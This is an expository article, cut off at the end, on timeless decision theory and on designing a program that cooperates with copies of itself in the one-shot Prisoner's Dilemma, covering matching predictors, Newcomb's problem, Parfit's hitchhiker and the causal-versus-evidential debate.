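# Timeless decision theory and building an agent that cooperates with copies of itself in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

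## The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and what the agent must do

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. According to standard game theory, two selfish players who meet once will and should defect.

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a rule for making choices. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that it yields mutual cooperation even in a single game. One way to examine this claim is to try to build an agent that behaves as the theory recommends. An agent here is anything that chooses a move, whether a person or a computer program. Before anyone can build one, they need to know which opponents it should cooperate with.

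### The game and its payoffs

Most accounts credit the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners in separate cells. Hofstadter's *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1983) instead describes a secret trade, in which two people who will never deal with each other again agree to swap money for diamonds. Each leaves a bag at one place in a forest and collects the other's at another. Each would most like to leave an empty bag and find a full one.

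In numbers, with your payoff first in each pair:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| You defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Textbooks use letters for the four payoffs: T (temptation) for a lone defector, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection and S (sucker's payoff) for a lone cooperator. Any game with T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma. With the numbers in this table, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2.

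The case for defecting is that it "strictly dominates" cooperating, which means you get more points by defecting whichever move the other player makes. If they cooperate, you get 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If they defect, you get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The same holds if you are unsure what they will do. If they cooperate with probability q, whatever you do, your expected score is 2q for cooperating and 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q, for defecting, which is 1 point more for every value of q.

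To follow the argument, each player needs to know only their own payoffs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised 2025). Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves from which neither player gains by changing their own move alone. Two players who follow the argument get 1 point each when they could have had 2.

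The argument depends on the phrase "whatever you do". It compares 3 with 2 and 1 with 0, each time keeping the other player's move the same while yours changes. If the other player's move is certain to match yours, the outcomes worth 3 and 0 never occur, and you are choosing between 2 and 1.

### Why the players meet only once

Most of the well-known ways to get selfish players to cooperate add something to the game. The best known is repetition. Suppose your opponent cooperates until you defect and then defects forever. Over n rounds you earn 2n by cooperating throughout, and 3 + (n − 1), or n + 2, by defecting from the start, so cooperating earns more if there are at least three rounds. In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran a tournament in which fifteen programs played each other and copies of themselves, with 200 rounds per match. The winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperates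 on the first move and then repeats its opponent's previous move.

None of this helps in a single game, because a player in a repeated game cooperates today out of ordinary self-interest, to affect what the other player does tomorrow. The motive also disappears when a player knows the game is about to end. Hofstadter imagines a trader who secretly learns that a trusted partner is about to die and is immediately tempted to leave an empty bag. Subjects in Flood and Dresher's experiment did not defect in all of its hundred rounds, but John Nash pointed out that this did not make defection irrational in a single round.

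Reputation works much like repetition, but with later partners instead of later rounds. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) mentions a recent benchmark that covers repetition, reputation, third-party mediators and binding contracts. The agent under construction can't rely on any of these, because it meets its opponent once, nobody else hears about the result, and no outside party enforces promises.

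### Kindness, correlation and prediction

A player might still cooperate out of kindness, but then the table no longer describes the situation, because payoffs are supposed to include everything a player cares about. Suppose you value each point the other player gets at some fraction k of a point of your own. Cooperating lowers your score by 1 and raises theirs by 2, so you will cooperate if 2k is greater than 1, meaning you care about them more than half as much as you care about yourself. If you care about both players equally, mutual cooperation is worth 4 to you, a lone defection by either player 3, and mutual defection 2. Cooperation then dominates, so you no longer face a dilemma.

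Readers find it hard to set kindness aside when the story involves two human prisoners. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* replaces one of them with a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary machine that values only paperclips. Humanity needs a scarce substance to cure a fatal disease, and the machine can turn the same substance into paperclips. Mutual cooperation saves 2 billion people and yields 2 paperclips. Mutual defection saves 1 billion and yields 1. If humanity defects alone, it saves 3 billion people and the machine gets nothing. These are the payoffs in the table above. Few people would give up a billion lives as a favour to a paperclip maximizer, so any reason to cooperate with it has to be something other than kindness.

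One possible source is correlation. Two players who reason in the same way from the same information tend to reach the same decision, even if neither knows the other's thoughts. Hofstadter's "superrationality" is based on this idea. The extreme case is a game against an exact copy of yourself.

Prediction is a separate reason to cooperate, because the other player works out what you will do and chooses a move accordingly. The predictor may be nothing like you and may face a different choice. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a predictor decides whether to fill a box that you may later open. The rest of this discussion is limited to correlation and prediction. Behaviour alone does not always make clear why players cooperate. In experiments, real twins cooperate more often than strangers do, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no suggestion that they do so by reasoning about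 correlated choices.

The two main schools of decision theory disagree about whether correlation and prediction should count at all. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best causal effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. When the players move at the same time, neither move can cause the other, so a CDT agent defects even against an exact copy of itself. An EDT agent cooperates with its copy, because its own cooperation would be evidence that the copy cooperates too. Philosophers have argued over this for decades, and both views still have defenders.

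### Agents that can read each other

Two strangers can only guess how their choices are correlated and what the other will do. To make correlation and prediction exact, theorists study transparent agents, whose decision procedure the other player can read. The philosopher David Gauthier introduced the term "transparency" for players whose intentions are completely visible to others. People are at best "translucent", though firms and governments that have to deliberate in public may come somewhat closer to transparency.

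For a computer program, the decision procedure is its source code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines an "open-source game" as one in which each player submits a program that takes the opponent's source code as input and returns a move. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) calls this full transparency and contrasts it with partial transparency, in which a program receives only a belief about which program it is facing. Partial transparency is closer to most real cases, such as an AI model that others can question but whose internals they cannot inspect. Full transparency is easier to build for, and an agent that fails there is unlikely to succeed with less information.

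CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects, are useful as simple test opponents. Both programs receive the opponent's code and ignore it. Their names come from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014). The blog post *Cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma* compares an unconditional cooperator to a sign with "cooperate" written on it.

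More interesting programs follow a conditional strategy, a rule that makes one's move depend on the other player's predicted move or strategy. Such rules don't always determine what the players do. If one player's rule is "do the same as the other" and the other player's rule is "do the opposite", no pair of moves satisfies both. If both players' rule is "do the same as the other", mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy it, and the rule does not select between them. Peter Danielson, a philosopher who designed programs for this game, found that some pairs loop forever and never make a move. An agent should therefore be specified as a program that reaches a decision, at least against the opponents it has to deal with.

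### The five tests

The agent should:

1. cooperate with a matching predictor, a player who predicts your move and is committed, out of fairness, to making the same move;
2. cooperate with an exact copy of itself;
3. cooperate with an equivalent agent, one that behaves in the same way but has different source code;
4. never cooperate with an opponent who defects against it;
5. defect against an unconditional cooperator.

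The first test involves prediction but no similarity between the players, and the second involves similarity. The third tests whether the agent can recognise similarity when the code looks different. If two programmers write the same procedure in different languages, their programs should not defect against each other.

Each test is easy to pass on its own, but it is hard to write one program that passes all five. The table below shows the points that CooperateBot, DefectBot and the intended agent would each earn. In the second and third rows, "copy" and "equivalent" refer to the program named at the top of each column.

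| Opponent | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Intended agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching predictor | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Exact copy | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Equivalent with different code | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| CooperateBot | 2 | 3 | 3 |

CooperateBot passes the first three tests and fails the last two, while DefectBot does the reverse. The intended agent earns as much as any agent could against each of these opponents.

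The fourth test is broader than its row in the table suggests. Barasz and colleagues call an agent "unexploitable" if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Defecting against DefectBot is only a small part of this. The agent also has to withstand a program that cooperates with nearly everyone but defects against this agent in particular, or one whose code is written to look trustworthy.

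### Being exploited and wasting cooperation

The fourth and fifth tests both cover cases where the agent should defect, and an agent that fails either one loses 1 point, but they guard against different faults. An agent that cooperates with a defector gets 0 points instead of the 1 it could have guaranteed by always defecting, and its opponent gets 3. Anyone who can read the agent's code then has a reason to submit a program that defects against it.

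An agent that cooperates with CooperateBot gets 2 points, when it could have had 3 by defecting. It still does better than it would under mutual defection, but its cooperation is wasted because CooperateBot would have cooperated anyway. An agent can therefore be unexploitable and still waste cooperation.

Two strategies from the philosophical literature differ on this point. Gauthier's "constrained maximization" is to cooperate with a player who would cooperate if you did, and otherwise to defect. Danielson's "reciprocal cooperation" adds the condition that the other player would defect if you defected. Danielson wrote programs that approximate each strategy. Both earn the same against DefectBot and against copies of themselves, but against an unconditional cooperator, constrained maximization earns 2 and reciprocal cooperation earns 3.

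In a true Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs already include any concern the agent has for its opponent, so 3 is better than 2 even if some readers feel that defecting against such a trusting opponent is unfair.

The main difficulty is telling a matching predictor from CooperateBot, since both cooperate with an agent that cooperates. They differ in what they would do if the agent defected, which a cooperating agent never sees. Cooperating with CooperateBot earns 2 when defecting would have earned 3, while defecting against a matching predictor leads to mutual defection, which earns 1 instead of 2. Suppose the agent cannot tell which of the two it faces, and puts the probability of CooperateBot at u. Cooperating earns 2 in either case. Defecting earns 3u + (1 − u), or 1 + 2u, on average, so it is the better choice only if u is more than one half. An agent that can read its opponent's code may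 be able to do better by checking how that opponent treats an agent that defects. PrudentBot, a program that Barasz and colleagues designed to pass the fifth test, checks how its opponent treats DefectBot.

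## Playing against a predictor committed to matching your move

The agent's first test is a game against a predictor that commits to making whatever move it expects from the agent. The predictor locks in its move before the agent chooses, and the agent chooses without seeing that move. When the predictor expects the agent to cooperate, it cooperates and earns 2 points, even though defecting would earn it 3.

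### How accurate the predictor has to be

Suppose the predictor is right about your move with probability p, whichever move you make. If you cooperate, you earn 2 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, so your expected payoff is 2p. If you defect, you earn 1 when it is right and 3 when it is wrong, so your expected payoff is p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − 2p. Cooperating is better when 2p is greater than 3 − 2p, which means when p is greater than 3/4.

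| Accuracy p | Cooperating earns | Defecting earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Even against a predictor who is right 70% of the time, you earn 0.2 points more on average by defecting. At 90%, you earn 0.6 points more by cooperating.

The same steps work for any Prisoner's Dilemma. In terms of temptation (T), reward (R), punishment (P) and the sucker's payoff (S), cooperating earns pR + (1 − p)S, and defecting earns pP + (1 − p)T. Cooperating is better when p(R − P) is greater than (1 − p)(T − S), which rearranges to:

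p > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P))

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the right-hand side is 3 / (3 + 1), or 3/4. R − P is the advantage of cooperating when the predictor predicts your move correctly, and T − S is the advantage of defecting when it predicts incorrectly. T − S is larger than R − P in every Prisoner's Dilemma, so the threshold is always above one half.

A predictor may also be better at recognising cooperators than defectors. Suppose it recognises 95% of cooperators but only 60% of defectors. Cooperating then earns 1.9, and defecting earns 0.6 + 3 × 0.4, or 1.8. With the payoffs used here, cooperating earns more when the average of the two rates exceeds 3/4, and here the average is 77.5%. A player that expects everyone to cooperate, and matches the move it expects, plays exactly as CooperateBot does. It is right about all cooperators and wrong about all defectors, so its average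 is 50% and defecting against it earns more.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known puzzle about a predictor, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. In front of you are a glass box, A, with $1,000 visible inside, and a closed box, B, which holds $1 million or is empty. You may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor has already put the million in box B if it expected you to take only that box, and has left it empty if it expected you to take both. In Yudkowsky's version, you have watched the predictor play a thousand of these games, and it was right every time.

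Each part of the puzzle has a counterpart in the game against a matching predictor:

| Newcomb's problem | Matching predictor |
|---|---|
| You take only box B | You cooperate |
| You take both boxes | You defect |
| The predictor fills box B | The predictor cooperates |
| The predictor leaves box B empty | The predictor defects |
| Only box B, and it is full: $1,000,000 | Both cooperate: 2 |
| Both boxes, and B is empty: $1,000 | Both defect: 1 |
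| Both boxes, and B is full: $1,001,000 | You defect alone: 3 |
| Only box B, and it is empty: $0 | You cooperate alone: 0 |

The match becomes exact if you replace the dollars with points. Box A holds 1 point, and the predictor puts either 2 points or nothing in box B. Cooperating then means leaving the 1 point in box A.

The threshold depends on the amounts of money. With Newcomb's figures, the formula gives 1,001,000 / (1,001,000 + 999,000), or 0.5005. So a predictor barely better than a coin toss is good enough when a million dollars depends on its prediction and you give up only a thousand.

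### Are the two problems the same?

The resemblance to Newcomb's problem is easy to see when one player is a matching predictor. In an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, neither player has to predict anything, but Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the two problems are the same, and that every Prisoner's Dilemma consists of two Newcomb problems side by side.

Lewis gives his prisoners the same prizes as in Newcomb's problem. Each may take a thousand dollars or leave it, and each receives a million if and only if the other leaves their thousand. Neither prisoner can affect whether they get their own million. So far, the only difference from Newcomb's problem is that each prisoner's million depends on what the other prisoner does rather than on a prediction about them.

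Lewis then argues that this difference is not essential. The prediction could come before, during or after your choice, as long as your choice has no effect on it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, provided your million depends on some process that could be used to predict what you will do. One such process would be to put a replica of you, possibly a poor one, in the same situation and see what it does. The most readily available replica is another person who faces the same choice, such as the other prisoner.

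According to Lewis, the two conceptions of rationality disagree when the replica's average reliability exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger one. For prizes of a thousand and a million dollars, the threshold is 0.5005. In the game used here, defecting is worth 1 point and the other player's cooperation is worth 2, so r is one half and the threshold is again 3/4.

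Lewis's argument does not favour either move. He thought you should take the thousand dollars, and should defect however alike the two players are.

José Luis Bermúdez objected in 2013 that Lewis can turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into Newcomb's Problem only by changing the dilemma. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, sets out the objection and defends Lewis against it. According to Bermúdez, the other prisoner can stand in for a predictor only if both prisoners are confident that they are alike enough to simulate each other. But players that confident cannot take seriously the two outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects. If two of the four outcomes are practically impossible, he argues, the players no longer believe that they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

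Badici replies that Lewis's argument doesn't require so much confidence, since it works with a reliability of just over one half. A reviewer of the essay collection *The Prisoner's Dilemma* replies instead that, on the usual assumptions about rational players, mutual defection is the only possible outcome of a single game, yet nobody concludes that there is no game. Céspedes also sides with Lewis in *There are replicas and replicas* (2013).

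Bermúdez later added that a Newcomb predictor is not really a player. Each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma has to consider what the other will choose, but in his view the predictor already knows what you will do, your choice settles what it does, and it has no preferences about the outcome. Badici answers that even a reliable predictor can be wrong and could have acted otherwise, and that anyone who sets out to predict presumably prefers to be right.

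Like an ordinary player, the matching predictor has a stake in the outcome: it earns 2 points from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, argues that whether a Newcomb problem is also a Prisoner's Dilemma depends on the predictor's preferences. In those that are, both sides prefer a correct prediction of one box to a correct prediction of two. But once the matching predictor has committed, it has nothing left to decide, so you only need to calculate the expected payoff of each move. Two ordinary players would each have to predict the other, and neither prediction can come first. An agent that can handle the matching predictor may therefore still get stuck against another agent like itself.

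Sobel raised another objection in 1985. You might be nearly certain that you will cooperate and, for unrelated reasons, that the other player will too. You then expect your moves to match, but if you defected instead, that would not be evidence that the other player had defected. Badici accepts the example and replies that Lewis's replica has to resemble you in its reasoning as well as in its choice. When you estimate p, you therefore have to ask what the other player would have done if you had made the opposite move. A long record of matching moves is not enough to answer that if everyone in it cooperated.

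### The case for defecting anyway

A causal decision theorist rejects the formula 2p because it relies on your move being evidence about the prediction. The predictor has already moved by the time you choose, so you cannot change the probability that it cooperated. The dominance argument therefore applies as it does against any other opponent, and you gain 1 point by defecting, however accurate the predictor is.

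Suppose a friend can see the predictor's move but cannot signal to you. Your friend hopes you will defect either way, because defecting gets you 3 points instead of 2 if the predictor cooperated, and 1 instead of 0 if it defected. So you know which move your friend is hoping for even though you don't know what your friend can see. If you cooperate, you go against the wishes of someone who has all the facts and wants you to do well.

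Causal theorists can also point to cases where choosing the act that would be good news is plainly a mistake. Yudkowsky describes an imaginary gene that makes people likely to chew gum and also likely to die of throat abscesses, though gum itself protects the throat. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die of abscesses, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Most gum-chewers have the gene, so anyone who hears that you have started chewing gum has reason to worry. You should still chew it, because avoiding gum will not remove the gene. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, whose 1978 paper Yudkowsky quotes, held that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as such cases. If so, a player who cooperates so that the predictor will have predicted cooperation is making the same mistake as someone who gives up gum to avoid having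 the gene.

The obvious objection to defecting is that cooperators score 2 points and defectors score 1. Gibbard and Harper reply that a good predictor who rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich, but that this does not make them rational.

James Joyce developed the reply in 1999 through two characters, Rachel, who takes the extra money, and Irene, who refuses it. Rachel admits that she would have been better off as the type who refuses, but she envies Irene's options, not her choice. In the present game, an accurate predictor has defected against Rachel, who can get 0 or 1 and takes 1, the most available to her. It has cooperated with Irene, who can get 2 or 3 and takes 2, one point less than she could have had.

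Schmidt-Petri (2005) argues in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* that game theory supports the same verdict. A player should take both boxes in a single game, but only one if the game repeats an indefinite number of times.

### Whether the game is fair

Yudkowsky agrees that some games are unfair to good reasoners. In his example, a predictor puts a million dollars in box A only if it expects you to choose between the boxes by alphabetical order. If you pick box A because you have calculated that it pays best, you will find it empty, while someone who picks it because A comes before B will find the million. You both chose the same box, but the predictor rewards how the choice was made. This doesn't show that alphabetical order is a good way to make decisions.

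He contrasts this with a "decision-determined" problem, in which the only fact about you that affects the outcome is the sort of choice you make. Your genes, beliefs and method of reasoning have no separate effect.

The matching predictor passes this check if its accuracy does not depend on how you reason. It predicts whether you will cooperate and makes the same move, and you both receive the payoffs in the table. A program that chose its moves alphabetically would cooperate, since "cooperate" comes before "defect", and an accurate predictor would cooperate with it, so it would get 2 points. A program written by a causal decision theorist would also get 2 points if a typing error made it cooperate.

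A predictor that defected against anyone who believes in CDT, whatever they were going to do, would spoil the game. Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem has a small fault of this type, because his predictor leaves box B empty if it expects you to decide by tossing a coin. An agent that takes only box B because of a coin toss then does worse than one that makes the same choice after thinking about it.

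The gum problem also fails the check, because the gene directly affects your chance of dying, whatever you choose. Yudkowsky accepts that a gum-chewer with the gene will do worse than people without it, but he doesn't count this against the gum-chewer's reasoning.

A causal theorist can ask for a stricter standard of fairness, under which the outcome may depend only on acts you have already performed. Yudkowsky calls problems that meet this standard "action-determined" and agrees that no agent can outperform a CDT agent on them. The game against the matching predictor does not meet it, because the predictor responds to a move you have not yet made.

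Yudkowsky's check answers the complaint that the predictor is biased against rational people, since the predictor's treatment of you doesn't depend on whether you are rational. It doesn't answer Rachel's objection. She can agree that everyone who makes the same choice receives the same treatment, but she is comparing the two moves open to her now, when the prediction is as far beyond her control as a gene. Yudkowsky claims to have shown only that a CDT agent who expects to face such a problem will wish it followed a different rule, not that CDT is irrational.

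### Parfit's hitchhiker

A similar problem can arise without a perfect predictor, as in a case described by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Your car has broken down in a desert at midnight, and the only other driver around stops. You have no money with you, but you promise a reward if the driver takes you home. You are a bad liar, and you never do anything that will leave you worse off. Once you are home, paying would only cost you money, so you would not pay. The driver can see this in your face and leaves you in the desert.

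Yudkowsky supposes that the trip costs the driver $20 in food and gas and that the reward is $100. A purely selfish driver will then stop for anyone who is more than 20% likely to pay. The driver tries to tell who will pay because only those people are worth picking up, not out of any wish to reward irrational behaviour or judge your character.

Real drivers read faces imperfectly, but when the stakes are high, a driver who guesses only slightly better than chance is enough to make it better to be someone who pays. Suppose the rescue is worth $10,000 to you, the payment is $100, and the driver guesses correctly with probability p whether you will pay. If you would pay, you can expect 9,900p dollars. If you would not, you can expect 10,000(1 − p). Being someone who pays is better when p is above about 0.503.

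Yudkowsky argues that CDT's expected payoffs are slightly wrong even when the predictor is only 0.0001 better than chance, but this error may not change the choice of move. For example, against a matching predictor who is right 51% of the time, cooperating earns 1.02 on average and defecting earns 1.98.

A CDT agent has one good reason to pay the driver: if future drivers will look up how it treated this one, paying now causes them to stop for it later. CDT handles reputation correctly as long as drivers judge the agent only by its record, but it goes wrong when a driver also relies on a blush or stammer that reveals what the agent will do.

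The hitchhiker's choice is harder in one respect than that of a player facing a matching predictor, because the hitchhiker decides whether to pay when already safe at home, while the player moves without knowing what the predictor did. This is a problem for EDT too. An EDT agent cooperates with a sufficiently accurate matching predictor because cooperating is evidence that the predictor cooperated. At home, the agent already knows it was rescued, so if nothing else depends on the payment, it keeps the $100.

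### Binding yourself in advance

A CDT agent who thought about the desert before setting out would sign a contract to pay any rescuer, because signing it causes the driver to stop. Similarly, an agent that binds itself to a move before the matching predictor examines it causally influences the predictor's move. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, an agent bound to cooperate expects 1.8 points and an agent bound to defect expects 1.2. A CDT agent would therefore give up as much as 0.6 points for a device that forced it to cooperate. With a predictor who is right 70% of the time, it would not want the device at all. When it decides in advance, a CDT agent uses the same formulas, and the same accuracy threshold of 3/4, that it rejects when the time comes to move.

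You have no similar reason to commit to avoiding gum, since no resolution you make now can affect which genes you have. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that the gum case and Newcomb's problem differ in structure, contrary to Gibbard and Harper.

Binding yourself may take resources, and the other player has to know about it. A private resolution is enough for a predictor who can read your mind, but it may not convince anyone else. You also have to anticipate the problem. Yudkowsky's solution is a general resolution to do, in every problem of this kind, whatever you would have wanted to bind yourself to do. An agent who keeps to this no longer needs to prepare for each predictor separately. But a CDT agent has no reason to extend the resolution to a predictor who examined the agent before the resolution was made, because the resolution cannot cause an earlier prediction.

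It is less clear whether this justifies cooperating or only binding yourself to cooperate. A causal theorist accepts only the binding, because it leads the predictor to cooperate, and when you later cooperate you have no choice. On this view, if the binding device broke after the predictor had moved, you should defect.

Yudkowsky thinks that deciding in advance to cooperate and deciding on the spot shouldn't be treated differently. The predictor responds to both in the same way, so someone who decides on the spot receives the same payoff as someone who decided a week ago, and doesn't have to pay for a device. He calls a decision rule "reflectively inconsistent" if an agent that follows it would want to replace it with another rule, as a CDT agent would here.

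A causal theorist can answer that the early decision causes the predictor to cooperate, while the late one only comes afterward. Wanting a different rule also doesn't prove that your current one is flawed. Yudkowsky himself concedes this, since anyone expecting to face the alphabetical boxes would want to start choosing alphabetically.

The hitchhiker case therefore shows that it is better to be an agent who keeps the promise, which nobody in the dispute denies. To conclude that paying is itself rational, you also have to accept that a rule should be judged by how well its followers do, including when others predict them. Yudkowsky accepts this standard and Joyce does not, and the case gives neither of them a reason to change their mind.

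Someone building an agent can set aside much of this dispute. A program's code commits it to how it will behave, and if the builder finishes the code before the predictor reads it, the code causally affects the prediction. Even a builder who believes in CDT will therefore write a program that cooperates with a sufficiently accurate matching predictor. But the builder cannot foresee every predictor and write a separate instruction for each one, so the program needs a general rule that leads it to cooperate at the moment of choice. TDT is one proposed rule, under which the agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the same computation that the predictor used to predict it.

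## Choosing the output of a computation

A TDT agent treats the predictor's calculation as its own, so it counts the prediction as depending on its choice, even though the prediction came first. The argument for this starts with an example about pocket calculators.

### Two calculators

Yudkowsky's post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) describes a thought experiment in which one calculator on Mars and another on Venus are about to compute 123 × 456. You examined both machines completely before they left Earth, but you haven't done the multiplication. You then learn that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088. You can conclude that the one on Venus shows 56,088 too, before any signal could have travelled between them.

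A standard causal diagram can't represent this. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. If two variables are correlated and neither causes the other, they must have a common cause. Once you know the state of all their common causes, learning about one variable should give you no more information about the other.

This rule holds for sealed envelopes. If someone sends copies of a letter to Mars and Venus, you can open one envelope and learn what is in the other. But if you read the letter before the copies left, you learn nothing more from opening either. With the calculators, you already know everything about the factory and the machines, yet you can still learn something about the display on Venus by reading the one on Mars. So the diagram must be missing a common parent. Yudkowsky adds a logical node for the result of 123 × 456, with an arrow to each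 display. A logical node is a variable that stands for the not yet known output of a fixed computation.

In his 2010 paper, Yudkowsky uses bets to defend assigning probabilities to the result of a multiplication, which some statisticians would object to because a product is a fixed number. Suppose two calculators are about to multiply 678 by 987, and you know only that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. You would give each answer a probability of 50%. If the displays were independent, there would be a 25% chance that the first shows 669,186 and the second 669,168, and a ticket paying $100 in that event would be worth $25. But nobody who trusts the calculators would pay even 10 cents for the ticket, because both will show the same answer.

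The node describes how our uncertainty behaves, and a reasoner who instantly knew every consequence of its beliefs would not need it. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that numbers exist somewhere and affect the displays.

### The diagram for the matching predictor

Suppose the agent is a program, and the predictor has run a copy of it to see what it will do. You could read the whole program and still not know whether it will cooperate, but you would expect its move to match the prediction. As with the calculators, the diagram needs a logical node, this time for the output of the agent's decision computation.

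Two arrows leave this node, one to the agent's move and one to the prediction. An arrow also runs from the prediction to the predictor's move, and arrows run from both players' moves to the payoffs. No arrow runs from the agent's move to the prediction, so a causal theorist is right that the move does not cause the prediction, but both have this node as a parent.

In TDT, an onlooker and the agent can use the same diagram, which Yudkowsky counts as an advantage over CDT. He imagines a causal decision theorist called Bob who watches a thousand games and easily infers what the predictor did from each player's choice. When Bob's own turn comes, he abandons that diagram and treats his choice as unconnected to the prediction.

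The predictor can use a shortcut instead of running an exact copy of the agent's program, much as the schoolboy Gauss is said to have summed the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one. If the shortcut provably gives the same answer as the agent's program, one logical node can represent both. If the predictor is only usually right, Yudkowsky gives the prediction its own node, draws an arrow to it from the logical node, and attaches a probability to the arrow. He calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc", because causal diagrams were not designed to represent uncertainty about mathematics.

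### The formula

The 2009 post states the rule in one line. Lightly rewritten, it tells the agent to choose the action A that makes this sum as large as possible:

Sum over outcomes O of: Utility(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

- The actions are cooperating and defecting, and the outcomes are the four cells of the payoff table.
- Utility(O) is the number of points the agent gets in outcome O.
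- "This computation yields A" sets the logical node to A. The computation in question is the one that is evaluating the formula.
- The symbol □→ means "if this were so, that would follow". To evaluate it, the agent sets the node and follows the arrows leading away from it.
- "Rest of universe" is everything else the agent knows, including its own code and the predictor's accuracy.

Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time. If the agent sets the node to "cooperate", it cooperates and the predictor cooperates with probability 0.9. If it sets the node to "defect", the predictor cooperates with probability 0.1. EDT arrives at the same probabilities by treating the move as evidence. CDT uses the same probability q that the predictor cooperated for both moves.

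| Rule | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDT | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 | Cooperate |
| EDT | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 | Cooperate |
| CDT | 2q | 1 + 2q | Defect |

TDT doesn't favour cooperation as such. If the predictor's accuracy is below 3/4, a TDT agent defects.

A CDT agent also needs a value for q. If it knows that it will defect, it can set q to 0.1 and correctly expect 1.2 points. But if it estimates q from the predictor's record, and the predictor has cooperated in 63 of the last 100 games, it expects 2.26 points from defecting and gets 1.2 on average. Yudkowsky points out that someone could exploit this mistake by offering the agent a third option, to defect and also place a side bet. For example, the agent might give up 0.2 points to place the bet and receive 1 point if the predictor cooperated.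 It would expect to gain 0.43 points from the bet but would lose 0.1 on average.

### Correlation without control

The chewing-gum case distinguishes TDT from EDT, unlike the predictor game, where both give the same numbers. The gene promotes both gum-chewing and fatal throat abscesses, but chewing gum lowers the death rate from 99% to 89% in people with the gene and from 11% to 8% in people without it. Suppose that 95% of chewers and 5% of non-chewers have the gene.

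The simplest EDT agent calculates its probability of dying given each choice. If it chews gum, the probability is 0.95 × 89% + 0.05 × 8%, or about 85%. If it doesn't, the probability is 0.05 × 99% + 0.95 × 11%, or about 15%. So it gives up gum, even though chewing would help protect it from dying.

A TDT agent sets its logical node to "chew" and follows the arrows from it. None leads to the gene, because no one assigned genes by predicting who would chew gum. The probability g of having the gene is therefore the same for both choices. The probability of death is 89%g + 8%(1 − g) if the agent chews and 99%g + 11%(1 − g) if it doesn't. For any g, chewing lowers the probability of death by 3 to 10 percentage points, so the agent chews.

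Yudkowsky also describes how the correlation between the gene and chewing gum might arise among people who think before they act. People without the gene follow a simple evidential rule and avoid gum, while people with the gene follow another rule and chew it. The gene affects which rule a person computes, but not the output of either rule. If a carrier imagines that the carriers' rule says to avoid gum, they have to imagine every other carrier avoiding gum too, so avoiding gum would no longer be a sign of not having the gene.

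This solution assumes that the agent knows its own preferences. If you notice that you crave gum, you can already infer that you probably have the gene, and you learn nothing more about it by giving in to the craving. Yudkowsky accepts that an agent who cannot observe its own preferences falls outside the theory as he states it. Defenders of EDT can use the same point, known as the "tickle defence", to let their agent chew gum, so the case counts against simple EDT but not against every version of it. But Ellery Eells, who developed a version of the defence, concluded that his agent would also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which corresponds to defecting against the matching predictor. Wolfgang Schwarz writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that Arif Ahmed and Huw Price have argued convincingly that medical cases like this one would have to be highly unusual to cause EDT any trouble.

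### Why the node has no parents

When a TDT agent imagines cooperating, it works out what would follow from that output but not what must have led to it. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009) discusses Gary Drescher's example of what goes wrong when an agent also works out what must have led to its output.

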